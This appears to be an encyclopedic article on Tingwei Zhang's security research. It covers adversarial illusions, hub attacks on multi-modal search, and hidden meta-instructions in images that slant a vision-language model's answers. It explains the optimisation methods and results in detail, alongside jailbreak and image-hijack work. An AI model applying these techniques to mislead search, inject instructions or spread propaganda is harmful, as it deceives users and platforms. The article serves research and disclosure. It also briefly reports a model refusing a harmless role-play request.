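# Tingwei Zhang's career and research on the security of multi-modal AI

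## Career, collaborators and research subject

Tingwei Zhang is a computer scientist who studies the security of multi-modal AI systems, which handle several kinds of input, such as text, images and sound. His papers show how an attacker can change a picture or recording so slightly that a person notices nothing odd, but an AI system mistakes it for something else. He has done this work as a PhD student under Professor Vitaly Shmatikov at Cornell Tech, Cornell University's New York City campus.

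Most of the research appears in three papers with Zhang as first author. One describes *adversarial illusions*, inputs that look or sound unchanged but that a system matches to a target the attacker chooses. Another describes *adversarial hubs*, altered items that a search system wrongly returns for a great many queries. The third describes *meta-instructions* hidden in images, which steer the tone or slant of an AI model's answers about those images.

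Little about Zhang is public beyond those papers, some talks and a few short biographical notes. The most useful note, from UMass Amherst's *UMass AI&Sec Fall '25 Seminar* (2025), describes him as a third-year PhD student, which implies he began his doctorate in 2023. It lists his interest as security and privacy in machine learning, "particularly in real-world scenarios and under adversarial conditions". The public notes don't mention his earlier degrees, any internships or his position in late 2026.

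### How he joined the illusions paper

On 22 August 2023, the first version of the paper that later won Zhang an award had only two authors, Shmatikov and his former student Eugene Bagdasarian (spelled Bagdasaryan in earlier papers). Its title began with "Ceci n'est pas une pomme" ("This is not an apple"), after the Belgian surrealist René Magritte. In UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian Wins Distinguished Paper Award at 2024 USENIX Security Symposium* (2024), Bagdasarian credits Shmatikov with the idea of linking the research to Magritte, whose art showed how images and texts could contradict each other. The two used a Magritte quotation and one of his paintings in a demonstration of the attack.

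Zhang would have been starting his doctorate at about that time. In an early revision of the preprint, Bagdasaryan, Jha and colleagues (2023) shortened the title to *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* and listed four authors, with Zhang third, after Rishi Jha, another of Shmatikov's students. Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2024) published the paper under the same title at the USENIX Security Symposium, a leading academic conference on computer security, with Zhang as first author. A footnote in the appendix on rerunning the experiments describes Zhang's and Jha's contributions as comparable.

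The paper's early revision attacks a single model, ImageBind, whose parameters anyone can download, and discusses defences without testing them. The conference version adds a second model, AudioCLIP, and thermal images. It also tests whether illusions made on one model fool others, attacks Amazon's commercial Titan model, and presents ways around several defences. The four authors' individual contributions are not public.

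### Papers and talks

The illusions paper received a Distinguished Paper Award at the symposium, which took place in Philadelphia in August 2024. Bagdasarian's CV lists that year's acceptance rate as 18.32 percent.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) published their work on meta-instructions, *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, at the same conference a year later, in Seattle. An earlier version circulated as *Soft Prompts Go Hard*. A soft prompt is a list of numbers fed to a language model in place of words to steer its output, and the altered images work in much the same way.

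Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) posted *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* as a preprint on 18 December 2024 and revised it in April and September 2025. The preprint's record up to that September lists no conference or journal, so unlike the two USENIX papers, it has no documented acceptance by peer reviewers.

Zhang is also second author of *Adversarial Decoding*, a paper on generating readable text documents that serve an attacker's purpose. According to the home page of its first author, Collin Zhang, the paper is in the Findings volume of EACL 2026, a European conference on computational linguistics.

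The illusions work was presented at USENIX Security in 2024 and then in a full session at the RSAC 2025 Conference, whose audience comes largely from the security industry (RSAC, 2025). The paper on self-interpreting images had a long presentation at USENIX Security in August 2025. That autumn, Zhang gave a talk at the University of Massachusetts Amherst titled "Exposing and Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Multi-Modal Representations". It is the only talk that covers all three of his first-author projects, and the abstract describes them as a single line of research on the weaknesses of multi-modal embeddings.

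### Co-authors

All four papers come out of Shmatikov's group, and the same few people recur.

| Co-author | Illusions (USENIX Security 2024) | Self-interpreting images (USENIX Security 2025) | Hubs (preprint, 2024) | Adversarial Decoding (EACL Findings 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitaly Shmatikov | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Eugene Bagdasarian | yes | yes | – | – |
| Rishi Jha | yes | – | yes | – |
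| Collin Zhang | – | yes | yes | yes |
| John X. Morris | – | yes | – | – |
| Fnu Suya | – | – | yes | – |

Bagdasarian did his PhD at Cornell Tech from 2016 to 2023, advised by Shmatikov and Deborah Estrin. He has been an assistant professor at UMass Amherst since 2024 and also works part-time at Google Research. His earlier papers with Shmatikov include *Spinning Language Models* (2022), on the risk of "propaganda-as-a-service". The hidden meta-instructions also produce political spin, among other effects, so that part of Zhang's research continues a topic the group studied before he arrived.

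Jha came to Cornell from the University of Washington, where he earned a bachelor's and a master's degree. His profile from a 2025 research internship at Microsoft lists his recent research subjects as the geometry of embeddings and the security of systems in which several AI agents work together. Collin Zhang began his PhD with Shmatikov in August 2023, after a degree at New York University, and has been a research intern with Qwen, the team behind a family of Chinese language models. Morris, who was also at Cornell Tech when the 2025 paper appeared, has written with Collin Zhang and Shmatikov on recovering hidden information from models, such as the prompt that produced a given output.

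Suya, an assistant professor at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, is the only co-author of the hubs paper from outside Cornell. The UVA Security Research Group's *Meet Professor Suya* (2024) describes his field as the vulnerabilities of machine learning models in the presence of adversaries.

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, could be mistaken for Tingwei Zhang's work because its subject is close to his and four of his co-authors wrote it. ML Anthology's page *Shmatikov, Vitaly* lists only Jha, Collin Zhang, Shmatikov and Morris as authors.

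### Shared embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network, called an encoder, computes to represent an input. Older systems such as Word2vec and GloVe computed embeddings for single words. A multi-modal embedding model has a separate encoder for each kind of input, and all the encoders map their inputs into the same space. A photograph of a dog, the word "dog" and a recording of barking should therefore have nearby embeddings, although the raw files are very different.

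Developers get this result by contrastive learning. They show the encoders many matching pairs, such as a picture of a car and the caption "Cars", and adjust the encoders so that the embeddings of matching inputs move closer together and those of unrelated inputs move apart. Some links appear without direct training. For instance, ImageBind's developers never trained it on pairs of sounds and captions, but its embeddings of a sound and the matching caption are still closer together than expected by chance.

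The papers measure closeness by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two embeddings $u$ and $v$ and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The value is 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Length is a poor guide because different encoders, such as those for sound and text, scale their outputs differently. In their papers, Zhang and colleagues call this closeness *alignment*. In the slides for their 2024 talk, they warn against confusing it with "safety alignment", which is about whether an AI system behaves as people intend.

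Even correct matches can have low similarity scores. Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured ImageBind on a sample from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Images and their correct labels had an average cosine similarity of about 0.29, against 0.10 for images and labels paired at random. For sounds and their captions, the figures were 0.21 and 0.01. One reason is the modality gap, in which each encoder tends to fill its own region of the shared space, so even a perfect caption is some distance from its picture. This does not affect ordinary use much, since a search system only has to find the nearest item. But it makes attacks easier, because a false match can beat the true one with a similarity far below 1.

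Applications then work from the embedding alone. A search system ranks every item in its collection by cosine similarity to the user's query and returns the top few. A *zero-shot* classifier, which was not trained on the particular categories, gives an image the label whose embedding is nearest. An image generator or a language model can produce a picture or a description from the embedding. Whoever controls the embedding therefore controls what all of these applications receive, including any built after the attacker made the file.

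The meta-instruction attack targets vision-language models, which answer text questions about images. It changes how a model describes an image but leaves the model's ability to interpret the image largely intact.

### Small changes

All three attacks rest on a perturbation, a small and bounded change to the input. If $x$ is the original image or sound and $\delta$ the change, the attacker submits $x + \delta$ and accepts a limit:

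$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

No single value in the file may change by more than $\epsilon$. In the hubs paper, Zhang and colleagues set $\epsilon$ at 16/255 for images. A digital image stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as numbers from 0 to 255, so each number may shift by at most 16, about 6 percent of the range. For sound, the authors in the early illusions preprint turn a recording into a spectrogram, a grid of loudness by pitch and time, and treat its decibel levels like pixels.

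The limit preserves what the attacker wants people to see or hear, such as an advertisement, and makes the file less likely to look suspicious to a moderator or user. An attacker who only wants to break a search system can drop the limit, which makes the attack stronger but more conspicuous. The figure of 16 steps is a convention from earlier research on such attacks. It only approximates human perception, since the same change can be more visible in a clear sky than on a gravel path.

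### What the attacker knows

The difficulty of finding the right $\delta$ depends on the attacker's access to the model. A *white-box* attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters, so they can calculate, for every pixel at once, which direction of change brings the embedding closer to the target. The attacker takes a small step in that direction, trims any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats.

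Zhang and colleagues argue that it is reasonable to assume the attacker has white-box access, since many systems run on public models such as CLIP, attackers can sometimes extract a private model, and a breach may expose one. They also appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. The point about public models is the strongest, because attackers normally have white-box access to the encoder when a company builds its product on a free one. The argument is much weaker for a proprietary model that its owner has kept private.

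White-box access covers only the encoder. An attacker can make an illusion without knowing what application will use the embedding, and can make a hub without knowing what else is in the collection or exactly what users will type.

A *black-box* attacker does not know the model's parameters. One way to attack is to craft the input on a public model and hope that it also fools the hidden one, which researchers call transfer. Another is to send the hidden model many slightly different inputs and use its outputs to decide which changes to keep. The talk slides also describe a hybrid, in which the attacker prepares an illusion on a public model and then refines it by querying the target.

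### Content from strangers

In Zhang's papers, the attacker is usually whoever supplied the image or sound, while the user and the company that runs the system are honest. This differs from many well-known attacks on chatbots, in which the user tries to persuade the model to break its rules.

In an attack using hidden meta-instructions, the attacker publishes an altered picture, and the victim is someone who later asks a model about it in good faith. Security researchers call this *indirect prompt injection*. In an attack using hubs, the attacker uploads an item to a collection that accepts contributions from the public. Zhang and colleagues name music platforms, online shops and social networks as likely places for this, because an attacker could gain from pushing a song, a product or a false story to the top of many searches. Collections that anyone can add to are most at risk, since an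 attacker would otherwise have to get a file past an operator who chooses every item.

The premise matters more because developers often use encoders built by others. Bagdasarian told UMass Amherst that reliance on external embeddings "has opened even private pipelines to adversarial attacks". A firm may keep its own software secret but use a public encoder. An attacker can download that encoder, take time to prepare an adversarial file, and submit it through the ordinary upload form.

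## Experiments on embeddings with full access to the model

Most experiments in the illusions and hubs papers assume that the attacker has downloaded the encoder, which makes the task easiest. These white-box tests can show that a particular model has a weakness, but not how often real systems are exposed. That depends on which encoders companies run, what they do to a file before encoding it, and whether anyone has a reason to attack. For example, attacks that work almost every time on open models worked less than half the time on Amazon's closed Titan model.

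### The illusion attack

To make an illusion, the attacker chooses an image or sound $x$ and a target $y$ of another kind, usually a piece of text. Zhang and colleagues then look for the perturbation $\delta$ that minimises

$$1 - \cos\big(\theta(x+\delta),\ \theta(y)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here $\theta$ is whichever encoder suits the input. The attacker lowers the value using projected gradient descent, a standard method that takes small, clipped steps.

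The white-box experiments need little computing power. Zhang and colleagues report using 7,500 steps in their appendix on rerunning the experiments, though fewer than 50 are enough to fool most models. One NVIDIA 2080 Ti, a graphics card sold mainly for gaming, could handle the runs.

The formula needs no term for a specific task, since the applications receive only the embedding. If $\theta(x+\delta)$ is almost the same as $\theta(y)$, any application should give nearly the same output for $x+\delta$ as for $y$.

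The target can even be an input the application would not accept. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an accessibility tool that turns pictures into spoken descriptions. The tool does not accept text, but an attacker can still influence what it says by aligning a picture with a sentence.

The similarity an attack needs depends on the application. A classifier makes a mistake as soon as the input's embedding is closer to the attacker's label than to any other label, while an image generator needs a closer match. In one demonstration, the researchers altered a recording of a barking dog to bring its embedding closer to that of the text "A classical concert". As the similarity rose, the applications' output gradually changed until they treated the recording as a concert.

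### Why a false match can be closer than a true one

On ImageBind, illusions with the standard perturbation limit of 16/255 had an average similarity of 0.96 to their false labels, compared with 0.29 between photographs and their correct labels. This looks odd for a model trained to give matching pairs similar embeddings.

Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, offer an explanation based on what contrastive training actually requires. For an image embedding $x_i$ with the correct caption $y_i$, training minimises

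$$-\log \frac{e^{-\|x_i-y_i\|^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-\|x_i-y_j\|^2/\tau}}$$

along with the same expression for captions. The constant $\tau$ sets how sharply differences in distance count. Suppose that the modality gap makes every squared distance in the formula larger by the same amount $c$. The top and bottom are then both multiplied by $e^{-c/\tau}$, which cancels. Training can reach a nearly perfect score as long as the right caption is nearer than the wrong ones, even if it isn't near.

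The gap also tends to persist through training. Encoders usually start with images and texts in two tight, separate clusters. Chowers and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, early training steps flatten each cluster along the line between the two clusters, and later steps align the matching pairs only in the other directions. Researchers have proposed other causes, such as captions that fit many different images.

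The attacker's formula uses the similarity itself and includes no competing captions, so the search continues long after training would have stopped. The altered picture ends up closer to the caption than the photograph the caption describes is.

### How well illusions work

Zhang and colleagues took 100 random items from each of four public collections: ImageNet for photographs, AudioSet for labelled sounds, AudioCaps for sounds with full captions, and LLVIP for thermal images of streets. They gave each item a random target, so they couldn't pick easy pairs. The table compares how often unaltered files produced the right answer with how often illusions produced the attacker's answer.

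| Task | Model | Limit on change | Unaltered: right answer | Illusion: attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label a photograph | ImageBind | 16/255 | 67% | 100% |
| Label a photograph | AudioCLIP | 16/255 | 27% | 100% |
| Label a sound | ImageBind | 0.05 | 23% | 100% |
| Label a sound | AudioCLIP | 0.05 | – | 99% |
| Find a sound's caption | ImageBind | 0.05 | 13% | 99% |
| Find a sound's caption | AudioCLIP | 0.05 | – | 99% |
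| Label a thermal image | ImageBind | 16/255 | 68% | 100% |

Where both figures are available, the attacker got the chosen answer more reliably than an honest user got the correct one. Each test had only 100 items, so a perfect score is compatible with a true rate of about 97 percent, but this uncertainty barely affects the comparison.

Much smaller changes were often enough. When each colour value could move by only one step out of 255, illusions succeeded 93 percent of the time on ImageBind and 90 percent on AudioCLIP. Sound was harder to attack on ImageBind, where the success rate for labelling was 13 percent at a limit of 0.005 and 67 percent at 0.01. On AudioCLIP, the rate was already 93 percent at the smaller limit.

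The attacks on thermal images did not all work until the limit on alterations reached 8/255. That test had only two labels, "Person" and "Street", and unaltered images already matched the attacker's label 32 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that thermal images are harder to attack partly because they have one channel instead of three, so there are fewer numbers to change.

### Generated pictures and text

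The results for generation are less clear, largely because the generators were poor. When BindDiffusion generated pictures from the ImageBind embeddings of unaltered photographs, a separate classifier labeled only 42 percent of them correctly. For illusions, the classifier gave the generated picture the attacker's label 64 percent of the time and included that label in its top five guesses 92 percent of the time. The researchers write that they kept only source images on which generation worked, which is hard to reconcile with the 42 percent figure.

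Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues later ran the released illusions through the same generator and got 62 and 90 percent (*Breaking the Illusion*, 2025). This is a useful check on the measurement, but it doesn't test how easily someone else could make new illusions.

Both groups also gave the altered photographs directly to an ordinary classifier. It recognised the original subject in 77 percent of them, compared with 85 percent of the unaltered photographs, and never chose the attacker's label. An illusion therefore fools systems built on the embedding it was made for, but can have little effect on an unrelated vision model.

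Zhang and colleagues aligned thermal street scenes with the text "A criminal with a gun" and asked PandaGPT, a language model that accepts ImageBind embeddings, what was in the image. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer described anything unsafe, and flagged 68 percent of the answers for the illusions and none for the originals. (The paper's prose gives 64 percent, but its table and the talk by Zhang and colleagues give 68.) This is a loose test because a description of any danger would count, even without a criminal or a gun.

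*Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration* (2025) reports that encoders similar to ImageBind, including LanguageBind and UniBind, also have critical vulnerabilities across six kinds of input.

### Natural hubs

An illusion has only one target, but a spammer wants their content to appear in thousands of different searches. This is possible because of *hubness*, which means that a few items in an embedding space are among the nearest neighbours of very many others.

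In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) measured hubness by counting, for each point $x$, how many other points have $x$ among their $k$ nearest neighbours. They scattered 10,000 points at random and set $k$ to 5. In three dimensions the counts were spread fairly evenly around the average, but in 100 dimensions a few points were among the nearest neighbours of a great many others. The skewness of the counts, which is 0 for a symmetric spread, rose from 0.12 to 5.4.

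The popular points, or hubs, are those near the centre of the data. A central point is closer on average to the other points in any number of dimensions, but this advantage grows in high dimensions. Most points then lie at roughly the same distance from the centre, so a point slightly closer to it has an advantage over almost all the others. Radovanović and colleagues proved a version of this for normally distributed data. In most of the 50 real data sets they examined, the hubs were closer to the centres of local clusters than to the centre of the whole data set.

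Natural hubs are a problem for search engines, which return them for unrelated queries. But nobody chooses which items become natural hubs.

### Making a hub on purpose

Zhang and colleagues make any chosen image or sound into a hub by moving its embedding to the centre of the queries. The attacker collects a sample $Q$ of queries, such as captions that people might type, scales their embeddings to length 1 and takes the average:

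$$c = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \frac{\theta(q)}{\|\theta(q)\|}$$

The rest is the illusion attack with $c$ as the target. Starting from an item $g$, the attacker searches for the bounded $\delta$ that maximizes $\cos(\theta(g+\delta),\, c)$. The search has only one target no matter how many queries were averaged, which limits the computation needed.

A short calculation shows why the average is a good target. If $h$ is the hub's embedding, also scaled to length 1, its mean similarity to the queries is

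$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \cos(h, \theta(q)) = h \cdot c = \|c\|\cos(h, c)$$

The length of $c$ is fixed, so the hub's average similarity is highest when the hub points in the same direction as $c$. This means the attacker doesn't have to consider the queries one by one.

### One image for 21,000 captions

The main test used MS COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs with human-written captions. The researchers put 5,000 images in the search system's collection and used 25,000 captions, five per image, as queries. They built each hub from 100 random captions and an ordinary image from the collection, with the usual limit of 16/255. They repeated this 100 times, adding one hub at a time.

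On ImageBind, the average adversarial hub ranked first for 21,136 of the 25,000 captions, compared with 102 for the strongest natural hub. The attacker had seen 0.4 percent of the captions, so nearly all the successes were on unseen ones.

The next table gives the top-1 rate (R@1), the share of queries for which the system ranks a given item first. It includes two network designs of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP.

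| Model | Right image first, no hub | Right image first, with hub | Hub first |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 48.4% | 10.9% | 85.1% |
| OpenCLIP (ViT) | 48.5% | 11.3% | 84.4% |
| OpenCLIP (ResNet-50) | 28.3% | 1.4% | 97.6% |
| AudioCLIP | 18.8% | 8.8% | 62.0% |

AudioCLIP looks the most resistant, but it was also the worst at finding the right image to begin with. Its results varied a lot from hub to hub.

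The hub mainly affects which result comes first. On ImageBind, the right image was among the top ten for 81.0 percent of captions without the hub and 79.8 percent with it. Someone scanning a page of results would usually still find what they wanted, one place lower, below the hub. A single hub would cause an almost total failure in a system that acts only on the top result.

Sampling more than about 100 captions helped little. Halving the limit on changes to 8/255 still gave an R@1 of 62.8 percent, and quadrupling it to 64/255 raised the rate only to 91.5 percent. The choice of centre mattered more. When the researchers aimed at the *medoid*, the real caption nearest the middle of the sample, instead of the middle itself, which no actual caption occupies, the rate fell to 11.8 percent.

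The attack was somewhat harder with sound. In a collection of 816 AudioCaps recordings, a hub ranked first for 52.2 percent of captions on ImageBind and 58.0 percent on AudioCLIP.

### The geometry in numbers

The hub wins without being especially close to any caption. Zhang and colleagues give these average similarities for ImageBind:

| Pair | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| A random image and all captions | 0.014 |
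| An image and its own caption | 0.311 |
| The hub and all captions | 0.392 |
| The exact centre of the captions and all captions | 0.454 |

When every similarity for a caption is at its average, an unrelated photograph scores 0.014 and the correct one scores 0.311, so a clean system easily finds the correct one. The hub scores 0.392 and ranks first, 0.081 ahead of the correct photograph. It would also rank first for any other caption with these scores, regardless of topic.

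The last row is the highest average any item could reach, by the formula above. The hub gets about 86 percent of the way there, despite the limit on how much the picture may change. It can still lose on some captions, either because they are far from the centre or because they have an unusually close photograph.

*One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP* (2026) reports the same weakness in the other direction. It describes a single text that scores at least as high as human-written captions for many different images.

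### Searching with an image

Hubs did much worse when the query was an image. Zhang and colleagues tested this on CUB-200-2011, a collection of bird photographs, using 5,724 images as queries to search 200 others, one for each class of bird. On ImageBind, the hub came first for only 5.5 percent of queries (its R@1). The right photograph came first for 55.7 percent, compared with 59.2 percent without the hub.

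They explain this with a conjecture that embeddings cluster by kind of input. On ImageBind, two random images have an average similarity of 0.292, so an unrelated image is about as close to an image query as a correct photograph is to its caption. A photograph that matches the query can be closer still. The hub therefore has to outrank closer matches than it does when the search is between images and text.

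The hub still ranked among the top five results for 62.2 percent of the queries and the top ten for 87.7 percent, so it would appear on most pages of results but rarely be first. However, reaching the top ten is easier in a collection of only 200 images than in a large one.

### Hubs for one subject

An attacker can use the same method to make a hub aimed at one subject by averaging only the queries on that subject. An advertiser may want to reach only people who search for cars, and an item that turns up in every search is easy to notice. Zhang and colleagues tried two ways of defining a subject, again with ImageBind and MS COCO and without any defence.

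For *word-based* hubs, they had ChatGPT pick 100 distinctive visual words from the captions and averaged all the captions containing each word. These hubs ranked first for 28.6 percent of the captions they targeted and in the top ten for 61.7 percent, but ranked first for only 0.2 percent of unrelated captions.

For *cluster-based* hubs, they used an algorithm to sort the 25,000 captions into 1,000 groups of about 25 with similar embeddings. A group might contain captions about outdoor adventures, including both climbing and camping. These hubs ranked first for all the captions they targeted.

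The difference makes sense because captions that share a word can describe very different scenes, while the algorithm chose each group for being compact. But the 100 percent result is also partly due to the test, which measured each hub largely on the captions used to make it. In a stricter and more convincing test, the researchers made the hubs from captions in a separate video collection, MSR-VTT, and the hubs still ranked first for 91.1 percent of the MS COCO captions in the matching groups.

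Cluster-based hubs would also be easier to detect. They ranked first for 8.6 percent of unrelated captions, or roughly 2,000 searches, about 20 times as many as the strongest natural hub. The word-based hubs missed most of their targets, but they ranked first for only about 50 unrelated searches each, so they would be much harder to distinguish from the natural hubs that a search system already has.

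## Experiments on hidden instructions in images

Zhang's remaining attack, the meta-instruction, steers the answers of a vision-language model (VLM). In the experiments below, the attacker again has full access to the model.

### Two conditions

Zhang and colleagues define a meta-instruction by two conditions on the model's answers. Let $p$ be the user's question, $x+\delta$ the altered image, $\theta(p, x+\delta)$ the model's answer and $z$ the property the attacker wants, such as a positive tone. The attack succeeds when

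$$\alpha\big(\theta(p,x+\delta),\,z\big)=1 \quad\text{and}\quad \beta\big(p,\,x,\,\theta(p,x+\delta)\big)=1$$

Here $\alpha$ is 1 if the answer has property $z$, and $\beta$ is 1 if it is an appropriate reply to the question about the image. The second condition keeps the attack hidden. A model that answered every question by praising the same investment would meet the first condition, but its user would soon notice.

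In the main example, the researchers showed LLaVA, an open VLM, a chart of a share price that falls sharply at the end, and asked how the drop could affect investor confidence. Given the original image, LLaVA answered that confidence could suffer. When the image contained a hidden instruction to be positive, it described the drop as a chance to buy at a lower price. When the hidden instruction was to be negative, it wrote about fear, uncertainty and investors selling their shares. One further version of the chart led it to recommend Bitconnect, a cryptocurrency scheme that collapsed in 2018, and another led it to include a web address chosen by the attacker. The positive instruction is the better demonstration, because the negative answer is close to LLaVA's answer to the original image.

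Other examples are more political. LLaVA described a photograph of armed men as showing a liberation army or terrorists, depending on the perturbation. It answered that the image alone did not reveal their cause when given the original photograph. The second condition can also be quite loose in practice. When the researchers asked why an apple was red, the version with a Republican slant led to the answer that it symbolised the blood of Americans who had died for freedom. The reply was fluent, but few users would find it normal.

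### Earlier attacks through images

Many earlier attacks used images to *jailbreak* a model, or get it to break its own safety rules. In these attacks the user is the attacker, so the output doesn't need to relate to the picture. One common method adjusts the image so that the model produces a fixed set of harmful sentences. When Zhang and colleagues tried this with a picture of a research paper and asked LLaVA for the paper's main focus, it replied that the focus was the opinion that humans are a plague on the earth. An honest user would see at once that something was wrong.

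Shmatikov's group had already tried attacks in which the user is the victim. In *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (2023), Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues altered images so that the model's first reply contained an instruction, such as a promise to talk like a pirate. Because a chatbot processes the whole conversation again before each reply, the model then followed the instruction it had written. It could still discuss the picture, but the victim could read the instruction in the first reply. The paper presents a handful of examples and sets no limit on how much the image could change.

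They had first tried to give the picture the same embedding as a written instruction, an approach closer to an illusion. This failed because the image encoder and the language model's word embeddings came from different models and had not been trained to match. Even if it had worked, the instruction would have replaced the picture's content, so the model could not have discussed the picture.

Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) developed two more systematic methods in *Image Hijacks* and tested them on LLaVA. In *behaviour matching*, the attacker collects examples of the desired output and trains the image to make the model produce it. With a limit of 32/255 on changes to the image, this made LLaVA give one fixed sentence in reply to every prompt in a held-out test set. In *prompt matching*, the attacker records how the model responds when its prompt contains a certain text, then trains the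 image to cause the same responses without the text. The researchers used this to make LLaVA answer as if the Eiffel Tower had moved to Rome. The written prompt worked on all 20 test questions, while the image worked on 40 percent of them at the 32/255 limit and 85 percent with no limit.

In prompt matching, the image only imitates the effect of a written prompt, so it can't be expected to outperform that prompt. Zhang and colleagues avoid this limit by taking their target answers from a different, more capable model. They describe behaviour matching as producing fixed text regardless of the question, which is a little unfair because Bailey and colleagues defined it for any behaviour that examples can describe, and in one of their attacks the output included the user's own words. The two papers therefore use similar training methods. The later paper mainly adds a new choice of examples, which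 answer varied questions about the picture with a consistent slant, and an attempt to measure both conditions.

### How an image becomes a soft prompt

A VLM turns the user's words and the image into vectors, joins them into one sequence and passes them to a language model:

$$\theta(p,x)=\theta_{dec}\big(\theta^{T}_{enc}(p)\oplus\theta^{I}_{enc}(x)\big)$$

The encoders $\theta^{T}_{enc}$ and $\theta^{I}_{enc}$ handle text and images, $\oplus$ joins their outputs, and $\theta_{dec}$ is the language model that writes the answer.

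Engineers add a soft prompt to this sequence and can adjust its numbers gradually, whereas they can only replace a word with another word. An attacker can't insert vectors directly into a stranger's conversation, but can supply a picture, which the image encoder turns into vectors. The attacker changes the pixels slightly until those vectors act as a soft prompt.

This means the picture contains no hidden sentence for the model to read. Zhang and colleagues also tried the simpler method of hiding faint text in an image, but it failed on all three of their models, which could not read even black text on a white background.

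To train the perturbation, the researchers had ChatGPT write questions about each image and answers that had the desired property. They then used projected gradient descent, as in the illusion attack, to make the VLM more likely to give those answers. Since each question has its own answer, an image that forced one fixed sentence would do badly in training, so the perturbation has to leave enough of the picture's content for the model to answer the question.

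Hiding an instruction in an image takes much more computing than making an illusion. Training and evaluating one image on a GPU with 48 GB of memory took about an hour for InstructBLIP and three and a half hours for MiniGPT-4. LLaVA took an hour and a half on two such GPUs.

### How the researchers tested it

The tests used three open VLMs: MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and InstructBLIP. The researchers chose 15 photographs at random, ten from MS COCO and five from ImageNet, with 100 questions for each. They used 40 percent of the question-answer pairs for training and 60 percent for testing. The limit on changes was 32/255, twice the usual limit in the illusions and hubs papers.

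They tried twelve objectives:

- a positive, negative or neutral tone
- formal or informal language
- answers in English, Spanish or French
- a Republican or Democratic slant
- an advertisement for Bitconnect or a link to the attacker's website

Separate classifiers scored tone, formality and language. ChatGPT judged political slant and whether an answer promoted Bitconnect, and a text search found the link.

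The researchers compared each altered image with the original image under two conditions, with no instruction and with an explicit text instruction, such as a request to answer in Spanish. A real attacker could not add that text to the victim's conversation, so the researchers used it only for comparison.

Each altered image was tested on new questions about the same photograph, which is reasonable because the attacker chooses the photograph. But if every test question was used, each success rate comes from 900 answers about only 15 pictures, so a different set of pictures could give noticeably different rates.

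### Hidden and written instructions compared

The results varied widely between objectives and models. This table gives the share of answers with the desired property in seven of the 36 combinations.

| Objective | Model | No instruction | Text instruction | Hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in Spanish | LLaVA | 0% | 1% | 21% |
| Answer in Spanish | MiniGPT-4 | 0% | 79% | 80% |
| Promote Bitconnect | MiniGPT-4 | 0% | 36% | 51% |
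| Republican slant | MiniGPT-4 | 0% | 22% | 45% |
| Informal tone | MiniGPT-4 | 1% | 60% | 18% |
| Positive tone | LLaVA | 13% | 68% | 41% |
| Negative tone | InstructBLIP | 26% | 2% | 18% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that all twelve hidden instructions achieve results comparable to explicit ones. *USENIX Security ’25 Artifact Appendix* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a guide to rerunning the experiments, lists this as the first major claim. The claim has some support, since the hidden instruction did at least as well in 27 of the 36 combinations. But "comparable" poorly describes 18 percent against 60, or InstructBLIP's results for informal tone, where the hidden instruction reached 21 percent and the explicit one 99.

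The count also overstates the attack's effectiveness. Even without the attack, the models answered in English, almost always formally and mostly in a neutral tone, so results for those three objectives are weak evidence that it works. Without those objectives, the hidden instruction did at least as well in 20 of 27 combinations.

Ten of those 20 wins came in the ten combinations where the text instruction succeeded less than 10 percent of the time. In the six where the text instruction worked more than half the time, the hidden one matched it only twice, for Spanish and French on MiniGPT-4. Each text instruction also had just one wording, and a better one might have succeeded more often.

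Written instructions can be a misleading baseline for judging hidden ones, as the results for InstructBLIP show. A written request for a formal tone cut the share of formal answers from 94 percent to 13 percent. The classifier rated most answers informal whichever tone the researchers requested, which suggests that adding any instruction disrupted the model's answers. The hidden instruction for a negative tone outperformed the written one, 18 percent to 2 percent, but did worse than no instruction.

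The comparison with no instruction is a better measure of the threat, since the victim of a real attack gives no instruction about tone. By that measure, the attack clearly works for several objectives. Political slant rose from zero to between 15 and 45 percent, and Bitconnect advertisements from zero to between 33 and 51 percent. For the nine objectives that the models did not meet by default, the hidden instruction controlled at most about half the answers, except for Spanish and French on MiniGPT-4. An attacker who reaches many people could still gain from that, but any one victim might not see the intended effect.

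### Do images recover suppressed abilities?

LLaVA almost never obeyed a written request to answer in Spanish, but it used Spanish for 21 percent of its answers about the altered images. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that training on image descriptions suppressed some of the underlying language model's ability to follow instructions, and that their images "unlock" it.

Their results fit this idea but do not test it directly. On MiniGPT-4, which did follow written requests for Spanish, the image gave almost no advantage, as the conjecture predicts. However, the researchers do not report giving the same instructions to the underlying language models without the visual part. A simpler explanation is that each image, which they trained on Spanish answers, may push the model towards Spanish words without restoring any general ability to follow instructions.

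They also show an image that made a model talk like Harry Potter after it had refused a typed request to do so. Their introduction attributes this to LLaVA, but the example's caption names MiniGPT-4. The reason given in the refusal was that an AI language model can't mimic individuals, which looks more like a result of chatbot training than of learning to describe images.

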